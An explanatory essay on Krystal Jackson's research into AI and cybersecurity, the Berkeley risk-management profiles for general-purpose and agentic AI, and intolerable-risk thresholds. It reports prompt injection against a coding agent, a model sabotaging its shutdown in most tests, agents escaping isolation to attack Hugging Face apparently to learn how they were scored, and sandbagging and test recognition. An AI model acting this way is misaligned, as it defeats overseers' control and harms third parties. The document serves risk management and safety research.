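# Krystal Jackson on AI cybersecurity and risk-management standards for general-purpose AI

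## Krystal Jackson's career and her early work on AI in cyber defence

Krystal Jackson is a researcher on artificial intelligence and information security. By mid-2026 she was Director for AI Security at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, where she led technical research on emerging AI threats. She had previously worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) on how AI changes attack and defence in computer networks, and then at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) on managing the risk of large AI models. At CLTC she coauthored two risk-management profiles, a paper on intolerable risk and a 2026 paper on cyber risk thresholds. Nearly all of this work is joint, so its claims are not hers alone.

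Jackson earned a bachelor's degree in ethics, history and public policy and a master's in information security policy and management, both at Carnegie Mellon University. CSET's biography lists a public interest technology fellowship at Carnegie Mellon before she joined CSET, but the Institute for Security and Technology's profile, *Krystal Jackson*, places that fellowship at the US Census Bureau. She joined CSET as a visiting junior fellow through a fellowship programme of the funder Open Philanthropy, and held that title in both August 2022 and June 2023.

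She has also worked at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, where she wrote protocols for evaluating the use of AI models in critical infrastructure. At the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, she helped the leading AI labs agree on safety practices and security standards. Her biographies don't give dates for these two posts. She held her Berkeley post, a nonresident research fellowship, before moving to her current institute.

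With Karson Elmgren, Jacob Feldgoise and Andrew Critch, Jackson wrote an early opinion piece on computing power, or "compute", for the website Tech Policy Press. In the version on CSET's site, they call for a common standard for counting the compute that AI projects use, much as accounting rules standardise how money is counted, partly so that developers know when a model is large enough to need extra tests.

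### Terms the later work relies on

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. The Berkeley authors use the term together with "general-purpose AI" (GPAI). Frontier models are among the most capable foundation models. Foundation models are difficult for risk managers because an ordinary safety assessment starts from a product's purpose, and these models have no single purpose.

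The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, the NIST AI RMF, which divides the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** set policies, assign responsibility and build the habits that the other three functions need.
- **Map:** work out the system's context, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- **Measure:** assess and track those risks.
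- **Manage:** decide which risks come first and act on them.

A profile adapts the general framework to one technology or use.

Benchmarks and red-teaming make up much of the measuring. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that is cheap to run and gives repeatable scores. In red-teaming, experts probe the model for dangerous capabilities or weaknesses. This is closer to what a determined attacker would do, but it takes expert time, and two teams may get different results.

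### Three models of attack and defence

In Jackson's first CSET report, *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, Lohn and Jackson (2022) examined whether attackers or defenders gain when a given technology improves. They took existing mathematical models of three cyber problems and changed the inputs to represent better AI. They put the equations in a companion paper of the same title. They wanted to make people state their assumptions in a form that others could dispute, and did not expect precise forecasts.

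**Phishing.** A phishing email tricks its reader into giving an attacker a way in. Each extra message to an organisation raises the chance that somebody clicks, and also the chance that somebody reports the campaign. Lohn and Jackson assumed that messages succeed or fail independently and that one report lets the defenders find all the others. If *c* is the chance that a recipient clicks, *h* the chance that a person reports a given message and *m* the chance that software flags it, then the chance of an undetected break-in after *N* messages is

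$$P = \left[1-(1-c)^N\right]\left[(1-h)(1-m)\right]^N$$

The first bracket grows with *N* and the second shrinks, so the attacker has a best number of messages to send.

| Case | Click rate | Human report rate | Software alert rate | Best number of messages | Undetected break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3% | 1.5% | 1% | 26 | 28% |
| AI writes as well as a human spear-phisher | 30% | 0.5% | 1% | 9 | 84% |
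| Same, with better detection software | 30% | 0.5% | 25% | 2 | 28% |

(The shorter report prints a human report rate of 1.5% in the second row. That looks like a slip: the formula then gives about 77%, not 84%.)

The increase from 28% to 84% comes from switching from mass mailing to spear-phishing, meaning messages tailored to one target. This doesn't require AI, since a person can write nine tailored emails by hand. Lohn and Jackson therefore expected little change for organisations that skilled attackers already target. They worried more about obscure organisations, which had escaped tailored attacks because nobody would spend the effort. Lohn and Jackson's sample email, written by the language model GPT-3, cost less than half a cent. The reassuring result in the third row is the weakest part of their argument, and they conceded that a 25% detection rate might be too optimistic.

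**Finding vulnerabilities.** A vulnerability is a software bug that an attacker can use. Testers find the easy ones first, and the rate of discovery then falls as a power law:

$$R(t) = C\,t^{-\alpha}$$

Here *C* sets the initial rate and α sets how fast it declines. For fuzzing, an automated technique that feeds a program altered inputs until it crashes, α was between 2 and 4 in earlier experiments. For crowds of people hunting bugs for rewards, α was about 0.4.

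The total number of discoveries approaches a ceiling if α is above 1 and grows without limit if α is below 1. With the companion paper's values and α set at 3, the fuzzer levels off at about 43 vulnerabilities. The human crowd finds roughly 107 in a year and 426 in ten years.

Lohn and Jackson therefore made the unusual recommendation to fund tools that search faster and be wary of tools that search more creatively. A fast tool that can find only a limited set of flaws can clear out most of them before the software goes on sale. But a more creative tool keeps turning up new flaws for years afterwards, each of which can be patched or exploited. I put less weight on this result than on the other two because real programs have finitely many bugs, as Lohn and Jackson acknowledged, and the model does not track who finds each flaw first. That matters because a creative tool has different effects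 when the software's maker uses it than when an attacker does.

**Patching against exploitation.** Once a flaw becomes public, defenders must write a patch and install it before attackers write working code to exploit it. Lohn and Jackson fitted a curve to historical data for each of these steps:

- **Writing the patch:** in 78% of cases a patch exists before disclosure. For the rest, delays follow a Weibull distribution, a flexible curve for waiting times, with most patches arriving within two months.
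- **Installing it:** adoption follows an exponential curve, with half of machines patched after about 100 days.
- **Writing the exploit:** about half of vulnerabilities have one within 50 days.

Adding the two patching delays gives the share of machines still unpatched on any day. Multiplying that by the chance that an exploit exists gives the share of machines open to attack. For flaws disclosed before a patch was ready, this share peaks at 41% after 55 days and is still 8.5% after a year.

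In the model, the delay in installing patches matters more than the delay in writing them. Removing the writing delay altogether lowers the peak by only about 13%. Installing patches five times faster lowers it by about 25%, and the equations imply that exposure at day 100 falls to roughly a quarter (the report calls this a cut of "400 percent", which cannot be literal). If AI wrote both patches and exploits instantly, 30% more systems would be exposed at day 100 than without either technology, because administrators would still be slow to install the patches. They are slow because a bad patch can do as much damage as an attack, and some systems cannot go offline.

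This is the most useful of the three findings because it does not depend much on the exact parameters and implies that a funder should fund work on testing and installing patches before funding work on writing them.

### A roadmap for autonomous defenders

The need for faster installation is one example of a wider problem in which defenders act more slowly than attacks unfold. In *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2023), Lohn, Knack and colleagues asked whether AI agents could take over some defensive actions. Jackson was the fourth of four authors on this joint project of CSET and the Alan Turing Institute in London. The team reviewed the literature, interviewed 23 experts and ran code from existing agents.

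Most AI in cybersecurity at the time detected intrusions and left the response to people. The paper described an agent that would also harden a network, interrupt attacks and repair the damage, with authority to make high-impact decisions. The agent would act only within the network it defends, which ruled out striking back at attackers elsewhere.

They concentrated on reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Training takes place in a "gym", a simulated computer network. At each step the agent receives observations, such as which computers look infected, and chooses an action. The gym computes the result and returns a reward and the new state of the simulated network. After many steps, a training program adjusts the agent's neural network to make highly rewarded actions more likely, and the cycle repeats.

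The scoring rule is hard to get right, because an agent rewarded only for keeping malware off every machine could succeed by switching them all off.

How far had this got by 2023? The authors looked closely at the second CAGE Challenge, an open competition built on an Australian gym called CybORG. Its network had 13 computers, each of which the simulation treated as a box in one of a few states of clean or infected. Defenders could monitor the network, clean machines or set up decoys, for 158 possible actions in all, and the winning agent considered only 36 of them. Its neural networks had 20,938 parameters (adjustable numbers) between them. AlphaGo, which beat the world champion at Go, had 8.2 million. Size is a crude measure of ability, as Lohn and colleagues noted, but other limits were more basic:

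- **Fixed networks:** the shape of the neural network fixed the list of devices and actions before training began, and nobody had a clear way to add a computer later.
- **Poor transfer:** agents often failed when the attacker's tactics or the simulated network changed slightly.
- **Scripted opponents:** the competition's attackers followed a set playbook. Stronger defenders might need to train against intelligent attackers, which somebody could then steal.

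Jackson and her co-authors found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use and judged the technology to be "years into the future". They asked governments and industry for larger and more realistic gyms for training agents, shared testing facilities, more data on real networks and attacks, competitions with prize money, and funding assured for at least five to ten years. They also called for research into whether defensive agents need offensive ones, and for rules that limit an agent's autonomy according to the harm a mistake would cause, modelled on the autonomy levels for self-driving cars.

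### How the forecast has fared

The choice of reinforcement learning was the first part of this work to become outdated. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer et al., October 2024) reported on a CSET workshop about AI agents, which Jackson did not organise, though she coauthored the report. It described agents made of language models inside "scaffolding", software that turns a model's text into commands and feeds back the results. Such an agent does not need a separate output for every possible action, so a new computer on the network is a much smaller problem. It also starts with broad knowledge that a reinforcement-learning agent would have to acquire in simulation. These agents were unreliable in 2024, however, and one that the participants tried reserved the wrong book at the wrong library branch.

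In August 2025, systems that drew on language models did part of a defender's job in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA. They found and patched planted flaws in open-source software without human help. The 2023 forecast therefore looks too cautious if it covers narrow tasks like this one. It is harder to fault for the agent that Lohn and colleagues defined, which has to act across a live network where a wrong move can shut down a business. Mistakes are less serious in repairing source code, which in the 2022 model is also the step where automation helps defenders least.

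Evidence from 2026 suggests that patching is still slow. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) found that the time attackers need to exploit a flaw is shrinking faster than the time defenders need to patch it. Sophos sells security products, so it benefits when threats seem urgent, but it also cites a change in official policy. On June 10, 2026, CISA cut the deadline for mandatory patching of the highest-risk flaws to three days. In the data behind the 2022 model, installing a patch on half of all machines took about 100 days.

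## How a developer applies the Berkeley risk-management profiles

A company that builds AI agents needs two Berkeley documents. The first, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), gives guidance mainly for developers of the largest models, arranged under the four NIST functions. Jackson is the seventh of eight authors on this version, 1.1, and was the last of six on version 1.0, in 2023.

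Version 1.1 has little on agents because its authors thought they didn't yet know enough about the technology in practice. Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman, Deepika Raman, Jackson, Evan Murphy and Charlotte Yuan published the Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile in February 2026. PPC Land's trade-press article *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) summarises it at length. The article often uses words like "mandates", but both profiles are voluntary.

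The general profile covers dozens of NIST subcategories, too many for most teams to treat as equally urgent. Barrett and colleagues therefore mark nine steps as the minimum. These steps apply to models a company keeps for internal use as well as to products, since much of the risk exists before a model goes on sale.

This invented example shows how the steps fit together. A company has trained its own frontier model and built a coding agent on it. The agent reads a customer's code, edits it, runs tests, and can start copies of itself to share the work. The company wants to sell two modes. In supervised mode, the agent asks a programmer before taking any listed risky action. In overnight mode, it works alone until morning.

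### Govern: decide who is responsible

Several companies may be involved between a model's development and its use, and each can assume that another has checked for danger. Under Govern 2.1, an organisation takes on a task if it has the information or ability to do something useful about the risk, could develop that ability, or is much better placed than the others. Because the rule covers abilities an organisation could develop, a developer can't avoid responsibility for a test by never learning how to run it.

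The model's developer does the testing that requires the training data or the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It also looks for likely misuse and passes on what it finds. A company that builds a product on the model examines the risks of that use and reports serious flaws to the developer. If the company also fine-tunes the model, training it further on its own data, it should consider taking on some of the developer's duties, because fine-tuning can add capabilities.

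Barrett and colleagues suggest three lines of defence within a company. The first is the research team, which reports to the chief executive. The other two, a separate risk team and the internal auditors, report to the board. Under Govern 4.2, the company also tells customers, regulators and others about the risks it has found, usually in a public document called a model card or system card. It can leave out details that would help an attacker, but should preferably still show them to auditors.

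For agents, Madkour and colleagues add policies on what an agent may decide, which tools it may use and whether it may set its own goals. They grade autonomy from L0, where a person directly controls everything, to L5, where the user only observes. PPC Land reports that L4 and L5 agents need an emergency shutdown, full activity logs and permissions tied to roles. On a similar scale by Feng and colleagues, which the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts, an L4 agent consults its user only when it needs approval in specified risky situations. The two scales may not match at every level, but the overnight mode is L5 on both, and supervised mode is probably L4.

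The example company made both the model and the product, so it is responsible for the model tests. Its customers still share some of the work because they know which passwords and live systems the agent could reach from their code. The agentic profile also recommends that business buyers demand to know an agent's autonomy level and write safeguards into the contract.

### Map: work out what could go wrong

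In Map 1.1 the developer lists the foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses of the model, including unintended ones, and identifies who they could harm. Barrett and colleagues want people from security, law, product design and other fields to do this together, starting at the planning stage, and to revisit the list at milestones and at least once a year.

The coding agent's list might start with a user who asks the agent to write malware. A less obvious entry is an outsider who hides an instruction in a public code library, so that the agent reads it and sends the customer's passwords to a stranger. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

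The company then decides which risks it will not accept (Map 1.5). Under the NIST framework, development and deployment should stop safely when catastrophic risks are present, until someone can manage them. For frontier models, Barrett and colleagues suggest a margin of safety between the worst plausible failure and the limit, because these models can have unpredicted abilities. One of their examples rules out an agent that is able to cause physical or psychological harm and has a substantial chance of departing from human intentions in ways its developer can't prevent or detect.

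Suppose the coding company adopts a rule that it will not release a mode in which the agent can escape its sandbox (the closed environment where it runs) unless a control reliably catches the escape. The company should write this rule down before it sees any test results, since it will be tempted to loosen it afterwards.

Map 5.1 concerns severe harm. Here the developer considers how large a harm could be as well as how likely it is, especially if nobody could reverse it. The factors to look for include:

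- failures that strike many important systems at once
- help with cyber, biological or other weapons
- an ability to deceive people into harmful actions
- an ability to recognise a safety test and behave differently in it
- loss of human control over the system

Barrett and colleagues expect the impact to be greater when more of these factors are present, but they had not yet developed a system for scoring them. Two teams could therefore rate the same list differently. For the coding agent, a shared failure is probably the easiest factor to overlook, because each customer would see only one bug even if the agent wrote the same flawed login code for thousands of them.

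The agentic profile groups its risks into seven categories. Its most useful addition is that an agent's abilities can create more risk together than the sum of their separate risks. The coding agent needs to read configuration files, some of which contain passwords, and to post on a public bug tracker. Each permission looks reasonable, but together they let it publish a password. The problem can grow when agents exchange messages, because one agent's error becomes another's input and a malicious prompt can spread among them like a computer worm.

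The developer also plans for human oversight at this stage. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, a critical post from March 2026, describes the checkpoints in Map 3.5. An agent's work goes to a person after a set time without supervision, after a set number of calls to other software, or when the agent requests something outside its agreed scope.

### Measure: test the agent and keep track of what no test covers

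Red-teaming is the minimum under Measure 1.1. Barrett and colleagues want red teams to test an early version of the model, before further fine-tuning, and again the final one, because the last stages of training can introduce new weaknesses. At least some of the testers should be independent of the people building the model. As a guide to effort, they quote Anthropic's estimate that experts need over 100 hours with a model to learn what it can do in one field. Testers should also consider the tools that a product might later attach to the model. This matters a great deal for a coding agent, because a model is more dangerous when it has a command line than when it can only describe an attack.

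Some risks have no good test. For example, a model might learn during training to appear cooperative while pursuing something else, and Barrett and colleagues say that current methods for examining a model's internals can't yet rule this out. Under Measure 3.2, the developer keeps such risks in a register, describing them in words if it has no numbers. Keeping the register is one of the least demanding steps in the profile, and it guards against the common mistake of treating an unscored risk as zero. Under Measure 3.1, Barrett and colleagues also suggest deciding in advance what would prompt a reassessment, such as a near miss, a control that stops working, or an unexpected jump in capability.

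Madkour and colleagues add tests of agents in groups, because an agent that is safe alone may do harm alongside others. Testers compare a group's results with those of single agents that each do part of the same task, and with human results where available. They also simulate problems such as a tight deadline or a partial system failure. For security, they first check the fixed protections outside the model, then test how well the model resists malicious instructions. That order makes sense to me, since a rule that blocks a network connection works even when the model follows malicious instructions.

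In the example, the red team finds that a single coding agent stays within its permissions. But when the agent splits its work among copies of itself, one copy passes a password to another that should not have it. The team also can't tell whether the agent behaves better when it recognises a test. The developer has to fix the password leak before release and records the uncertainty about test behaviour in the register.

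### Manage: decide whether to release, and keep the ability to stop

The go/no-go decision in Manage 1.1 draws on all the earlier steps. Barrett and colleagues want developers to make this decision before release and also before other major stages or investments, such as an expensive training run, when stopping costs less.

The Berkeley profiles list controls for each stage of a model's life. They suggest that developers increase the computing power used in training by no more than a factor of three at a time and test after each increase, so that they might detect a dangerous ability while it is still weak. Before release, the developer applies least privilege, a security principle that gives a system only the access it needs and denies all other requests by default.

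The developer should release the model in stages. This matters most if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, because it can't recall them afterward or shut down the systems that other people build with them. The developer should also consider an emergency shutdown procedure, such as a direct line to the cloud company that runs the hardware, whose staff can cut the power on request.

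The agentic profile's longest set of controls addresses loss of control. Automated monitoring handles routine actions, people review unusual or high-stakes ones, and a senior committee reviews the most critical. Other AI systems can do some of the first-line monitoring when the stakes are low. A developer that can't see enough of an agent's reasoning should treat the agent as untrusted and rely on outside limits such as a strong sandbox.

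An agent can be shut down automatically, for instance when it tries to access data outside its scope, and the shutdown can be partial or complete depending on severity. Manual shutdown remains available as a last resort. After a shutdown, the organisation finds the cause and fixes it before turning the agent back on.

The coding company rejects the overnight mode because it has no reliable way to stop copies of the agent from sharing passwords while nobody is watching. It releases the supervised mode to a small group of customers, with the copying feature switched off. Each task gets its own temporary password, a programmer approves any change to a live system, and the weights stay private. The company records the options it considered and its reasons, as Barrett and colleagues recommend, and sets a date to reconsider the overnight mode.

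Another company could follow the same steps and release both modes. Under the profiles, a developer must set a limit and explain its decision, but it has much freedom in choosing the limit.

### Tests on real models and signs of adoption

The Berkeley team tried the guidance on GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 and rated how far each model fulfilled each step, as they describe in Tech Policy Press' *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*. For version 1.1, they tested newer models and published the results separately as *Retrospective Test Use*.

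This kind of test can show whether the steps are concrete enough to rate, but not whether they would have changed a decision, because the developers had already made their decisions. Barrett and colleagues also took part of their guidance from what leading companies, including OpenAI and DeepMind, were already doing, so a good rating for those companies' models would be weak evidence that the guidance adds anything.

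Evidence of adoption is thin. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), a research agenda, names the "CLTC risk profile" among emerging frameworks that examine both an agent's result and how the agent reached it. This citation doesn't show that any developer has used the profile to decide on a release. Cost may be one obstacle. Madkour and colleagues acknowledge that managing agents takes more resources than managing general-purpose models, and that competition may push companies to spend less on that work.

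### The Stanford critique

The Stanford post calls the agentic profile the most comprehensive public framework of its kind but argues that its controls don't fit the agents it describes. The critic is promoting a rival catalogue of 48 controls, the AI Life Cycle Core Principles, and the post reports no tests of those controls. Still, its three main criticisms are specific enough to check against PPC Land's news summary of the profile. The summary can show that the profile includes a control, but not how carefully Madkour and colleagues worded it.

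Checkpoints based on time or number of calls can come too late, as one critic objects, because an agent may search, fetch data and delegate work in one continuous run. If the coding agent deletes a database on its 12th call, a checkpoint at the 200th is no help. But the objection doesn't apply to the whole profile. PPC Land reports that the guidance includes checks on an agent's plan before it runs, human approval for any communication with the outside world, and mandatory review of high-risk actions. Even in Map 3.5, a request outside the agreed scope can trigger a review before the agent acts. The critic's alternative, human approval before specified sensitive actions, is much the same idea. Both approaches share a weakness, because people who approve hundreds of requests a day stop reading them.

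**Shutdown is a single event.** The critic's best argument is that an agent may already have started other agents and given them passwords, and "killing the parent does not recall the children." Besides full shutdown, the profile does include partial shutdowns, restrictions on particular abilities, and an investigation before restart. However, PPC Land describes no procedure for finding and stopping the agents that a stopped agent has left running, and I think this part of the charge stands. The coding company would need a list of every running agent and a way to cancel all their passwords at once.

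The critic also objects that an agent might resist being turned off, and notes that the profile itself cites a model that sabotaged its shutdown in 79 of 100 tests. Madkour and colleagues call for safeguards against this, but such safeguards are much harder to build than to ask for. The general profile only points to research on "safe interruptibility", which means designing a system so that it doesn't learn to avoid interruption.

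The critic objects that permissions are static, because the profile acknowledges that an agent's scope can grow and shrink but relies on boundaries fixed in advance. This is only partly right, since the profile lets an organisation withdraw access during a run when something triggers a restriction, so permissions can at least shrink. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a more fully dynamic approach, in which permissions are tied to the current task instead of the agent, change with the task, and widen only with explicit authorisation. The critic's own filter also relies on something fixed in advance, because it checks each action against a prewritten list of approved ones.

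The third charge reflects a harder problem. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues that checking permissions one at a time misses two kinds of power. An agent with no access to secret data may still be able to approve someone else's access, and it may achieve through other agents what it can't do itself. Tighter permissions for each agent would not solve this. Madkour and colleagues recognise the danger of combinations when they map risks, but they apply least privilege to tools and data, which addresses only part of that danger.

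### The guidance on groups and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

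The two profiles had already covered much of this, the agentic profile five months earlier. In a footnote to Map 5.1, Barrett and colleagues recommended sandboxes and limited internet access for agents with hazardous capabilities. Madkour and colleagues warned about hidden communication between agents, and advised developers to limit what agents can share and to keep their traffic separate. They also called for testing whole groups of agents.

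It is less clear that following it would have prevented the break-in. The agents were already supposed to be isolated, and the isolation failed. A developer who reads "use a sandbox" still has to find out whether the sandbox can contain hundreds of capable agents working together, and it is safest to do that before the evaluation starts. The invented coding company made its most careful decision at release, but the OpenAI agents did their damage during testing, so a developer has good reason to make a go/no-go decision before a large evaluation as well.

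## How to decide when a model's risk is intolerable

The Berkeley profiles leave each developer to choose its own risk limits. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to set and publish the thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and 27 countries and the European Union said they would define thresholds too. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) offered both groups a method and some draft limits. Jackson is the fourth of the paper's five authors.

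They define an intolerable risk as one of severe harm to public safety or human rights, of inequality or economic loss, or of an unwelcome change in a society's values. The cause can be deliberate misuse, a system failure, a chain of unintended events, or several failures at once. Their November 2024 draft covered only abilities that a malicious person could exploit. After a workshop they added slower harms, such as large-scale discrimination, and ended with eight categories:

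| Category | What would be intolerable |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | The model is substantially more useful than the internet, papers and manuals for planning or carrying out an attack |
| Cyber attacks | It can help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks, or brings new targets within reach |
| Model autonomy | It can copy itself or escape, or substantially speeds up AI research |
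| Persuasion and manipulation | It outdoes existing methods of fraud, or produces misinformation that does immediate severe harm |
| Deception | It can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators |
| Toxicity | It produces illegal content on request, or its output has a strong link to large-scale violence |
| Discrimination | It fails industry fairness standards and produces substantially unequal outcomes |
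| Socioeconomic disruption | It can displace so many jobs, without remedies such as a basic income, that large groups can't support themselves |

Raman and colleagues want thresholds specific enough that different evaluators would reach the same verdict. Few of these entries meet that standard, because evaluators can interpret "substantially" very differently. The entry on toxicity is too strict if read literally, since a single illegal answer would make a model's risk intolerable. Raman and colleagues work out detailed numerical rules only for weapons and deception.

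### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A compute threshold limits the amount of calculation used in training. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A capability threshold limits what a model can do, and a risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. The risk threshold in US aviation is that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour.

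In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose different uses for compute, capability and risk thresholds. Compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to harm, so compute thresholds should only identify models that need a closer look. Capability thresholds should trigger safety measures. Risk thresholds are in theory the best basis for a decision, because they concern the harm itself.

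Koessler and colleagues give other arguments for risk thresholds. A company can measure different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and divide its safety budget accordingly. A limit fixed in advance is harder to loosen, and it also commits the company to act on its risk estimates. A regulator can also set the limit without prescribing safety measures that may soon be out of date.

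Their main argument against a strict limit on risk is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There are few past incidents, and the worst harms are rare. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might attack. A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. General-purpose models have more uses than anyone can foresee, and people disagree about how much risk a given benefit justifies.

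How much a model may acceptably raise an attack's chance of success depends heavily on how often attacks are expected to be attempted. Suppose a regulator will accept a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of a certain kind of successful attack, and somebody attempts one in 2% of years. A model may then raise the chance that an attempt succeeds by up to 5 percentage points, since 2% of 5 is 0.1. If attempts occur in 0.2% of years, the limit is 50 points, and if they occur in 20% of years, it is half a point. Real estimates can be this uncertain. Raman and colleagues cite an estimate that accidental laboratory releases could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years, and critics disputed even that range.

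Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. Raman and colleagues also recommend combining several kinds of evidence, and they prefer setting "good, not perfect" limits now to waiting for exact ones.

### Testing the model and choosing a baseline

For testing, Raman and colleagues draw on an earlier Berkeley paper, *Benchmark Early and Red Team Often*. As they summarise it, a developer first runs cheap open benchmarks. If the scores suggest high dual-use potential, meaning abilities that could do serious harm as well as good, experts then red-team the model in depth. The experts can use details too sensitive for a public benchmark.

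The red team should have a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, and should be able to add tools to it or fine-tune it wherever users could. Raman and colleagues judged that attackers could get around virtually all the safeguards of the time, so they want some thresholds to apply regardless of safeguards. This is stricter than the Seoul wording, under which adequate mitigation can make a severe risk tolerable.

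The result then needs a baseline. For a novice, this is usually the internet without AI, and for a trained scientist it might include specialist textbooks. A company could also compare its new model with those already on the market, but Raman and colleagues warn that risk can build up unnoticed if this is the only comparison. If five releases in a row each add 10 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success, each increase may seem acceptable even though the total is 50 points. Anthropic's October 2024 policy avoided this problem by using the web as it stood in about 2023 as a fixed baseline.

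### The rules for weapons uplift

Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance when a model helps. To measure it, researchers give one group the internet and another group the internet plus the model, and experts grade both groups' work. Raman and colleagues then apply one of two rules, depending on how the experts graded it:

- If they estimated an attacker's chance of success, or scored a plan for qualities such as accuracy and completeness, a rise of at least 25 percentage points is intolerable.
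- If they used another measure and compared it with expert performance, the model is intolerable when it takes novices at least halfway to expert level, provided the rise is at least 10 points.

Crossing the line at any relevant stage of an attack is enough. These invented scores show how differently the rules can treat the same result:

| Novices alone | Novices with the model | Experts | 25-point rule | Halfway rule |
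|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 60% | Not met: rise of 20 | Met: halfway is 40% |
| 20% | 46% | 90% | Met: rise of 26 | Not met: halfway is 55% |
| 20% | 26% | 30% | Not met: rise of 6 | Not met: past halfway, but rise under 10 |
| 1% | 20% | 60% | Not met: rise of 19 | Not met: halfway is 30.5% |

In the top row, whether the model's risk is intolerable depends on the measure used. The halfway rule is stricter when experts beat novices by between 20 and 50 points. A developer should therefore choose both the measure and the limit before the test.

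The bottom row is more worrying because the model makes novices 20 times as likely to succeed, and neither rule classifies that risk as intolerable. It is hard to call 19 extra successes in every 100 attempts tolerable if one success could kill thousands of people. Absolute percentage points are still the right unit for counting expected harm, which is why Koessler and colleagues defend them.

Raman and colleagues call their figures provisional, and they set the 25-point figure to match a "yellow line" that Anthropic was already using, not by calculating acceptable harm. Anthropic's "red line" came only when a non-expert reached expert level. The halfway rule applies well before that point, which leaves a margin of safety. This margin matters most when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because users can then strengthen the model.

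### What a wide confidence interval changes

If the rise from 20% to 40% came from a study with 50 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, would run from 2.5 to 37.5 points. The best estimate, 20 points, is below 25 points, but the upper end of the interval is far above it.

Raman and colleagues let a developer compare either figure with the threshold, but they add in a footnote that the developer should run a larger study if the interval overlaps the threshold. If the success rates stayed the same, that study would need more than 600 people in each group to bring the upper end of the interval below 25 points.

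Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on tasks that modelled a sensitive virology procedure. Of these, 77 had access to leading AI models and the internet, and 76 had access to the internet alone.

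In the AI group, 5.2% of participants completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without AI. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +6 points, well below the 25-point threshold. For cell culture, one of the three tasks, the rates were 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without, and the interval runs from about −2 to +29 points, which includes the threshold. If cell culture counts as a relevant stage of an attack, a cautious evaluator couldn't clear these models without a larger trial.

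Hong and colleagues designed their trial to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4% on the core sequence. Even that large effect, 21.6 points, would not have triggered the 25-point rule. The halfway rule might have caught it, but the trial had no expert group to set the upper end of the scale.

The trial supports the advice to follow benchmarks with other tests, because models that outscored experts on biology benchmarks gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory. It can't show that current models are safe, because it tested models from mid-2025 and participants had only four hours of training in how to use them. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst case.

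### Models that recognise a test

All of this testing fails if a model hides what it can do by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call "sandbagging". Raman and colleagues are highly confident in their general rule that a model is intolerable if it can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators. But, like Barrett and colleagues, they found no sufficiently reliable way to detect such deception.

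They therefore propose a provisional rule based on something easier to measure. A model's risk is intolerable if the model can correctly tell evaluation from deployment at least 60% of the time, unless there is strong evidence that it is aligned (that it really pursues what its developers intend). At that point the developer should stop scaling the model up and treat its other test results with suspicion.

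A model that guesses will get 50% right on average, so its chance of reaching the 60% threshold depends heavily on the number of questions, which Raman and colleagues don't specify. That chance is about 3% with 100 questions and about 25% with 20. They also want frequent tests during training. Over 20 separate tests of 100 questions each, a guessing model has about a 44% chance of reaching the threshold at least once.

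Raman and colleagues point out the more serious problem that a model able to recognise tests could answer this one at random, score 50% and appear unaware. A low score therefore doesn't rule out that ability, although a high score is still evidence of it.

Two studies offer evidence on whether any models have passed the line. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort records of conversations and coding sessions into tests and real use. They report each model's AUROC, the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. The paper also reports that an earlier study by Needham and colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agents' work.

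AUROC is not the percentage of correct answers, but the two are related. Suppose half the records are tests, and the best possible cutoff on a model's ratings sorts a share *b* of them correctly. AUROC can then be no higher than

$$1-2(1-b)^2$$

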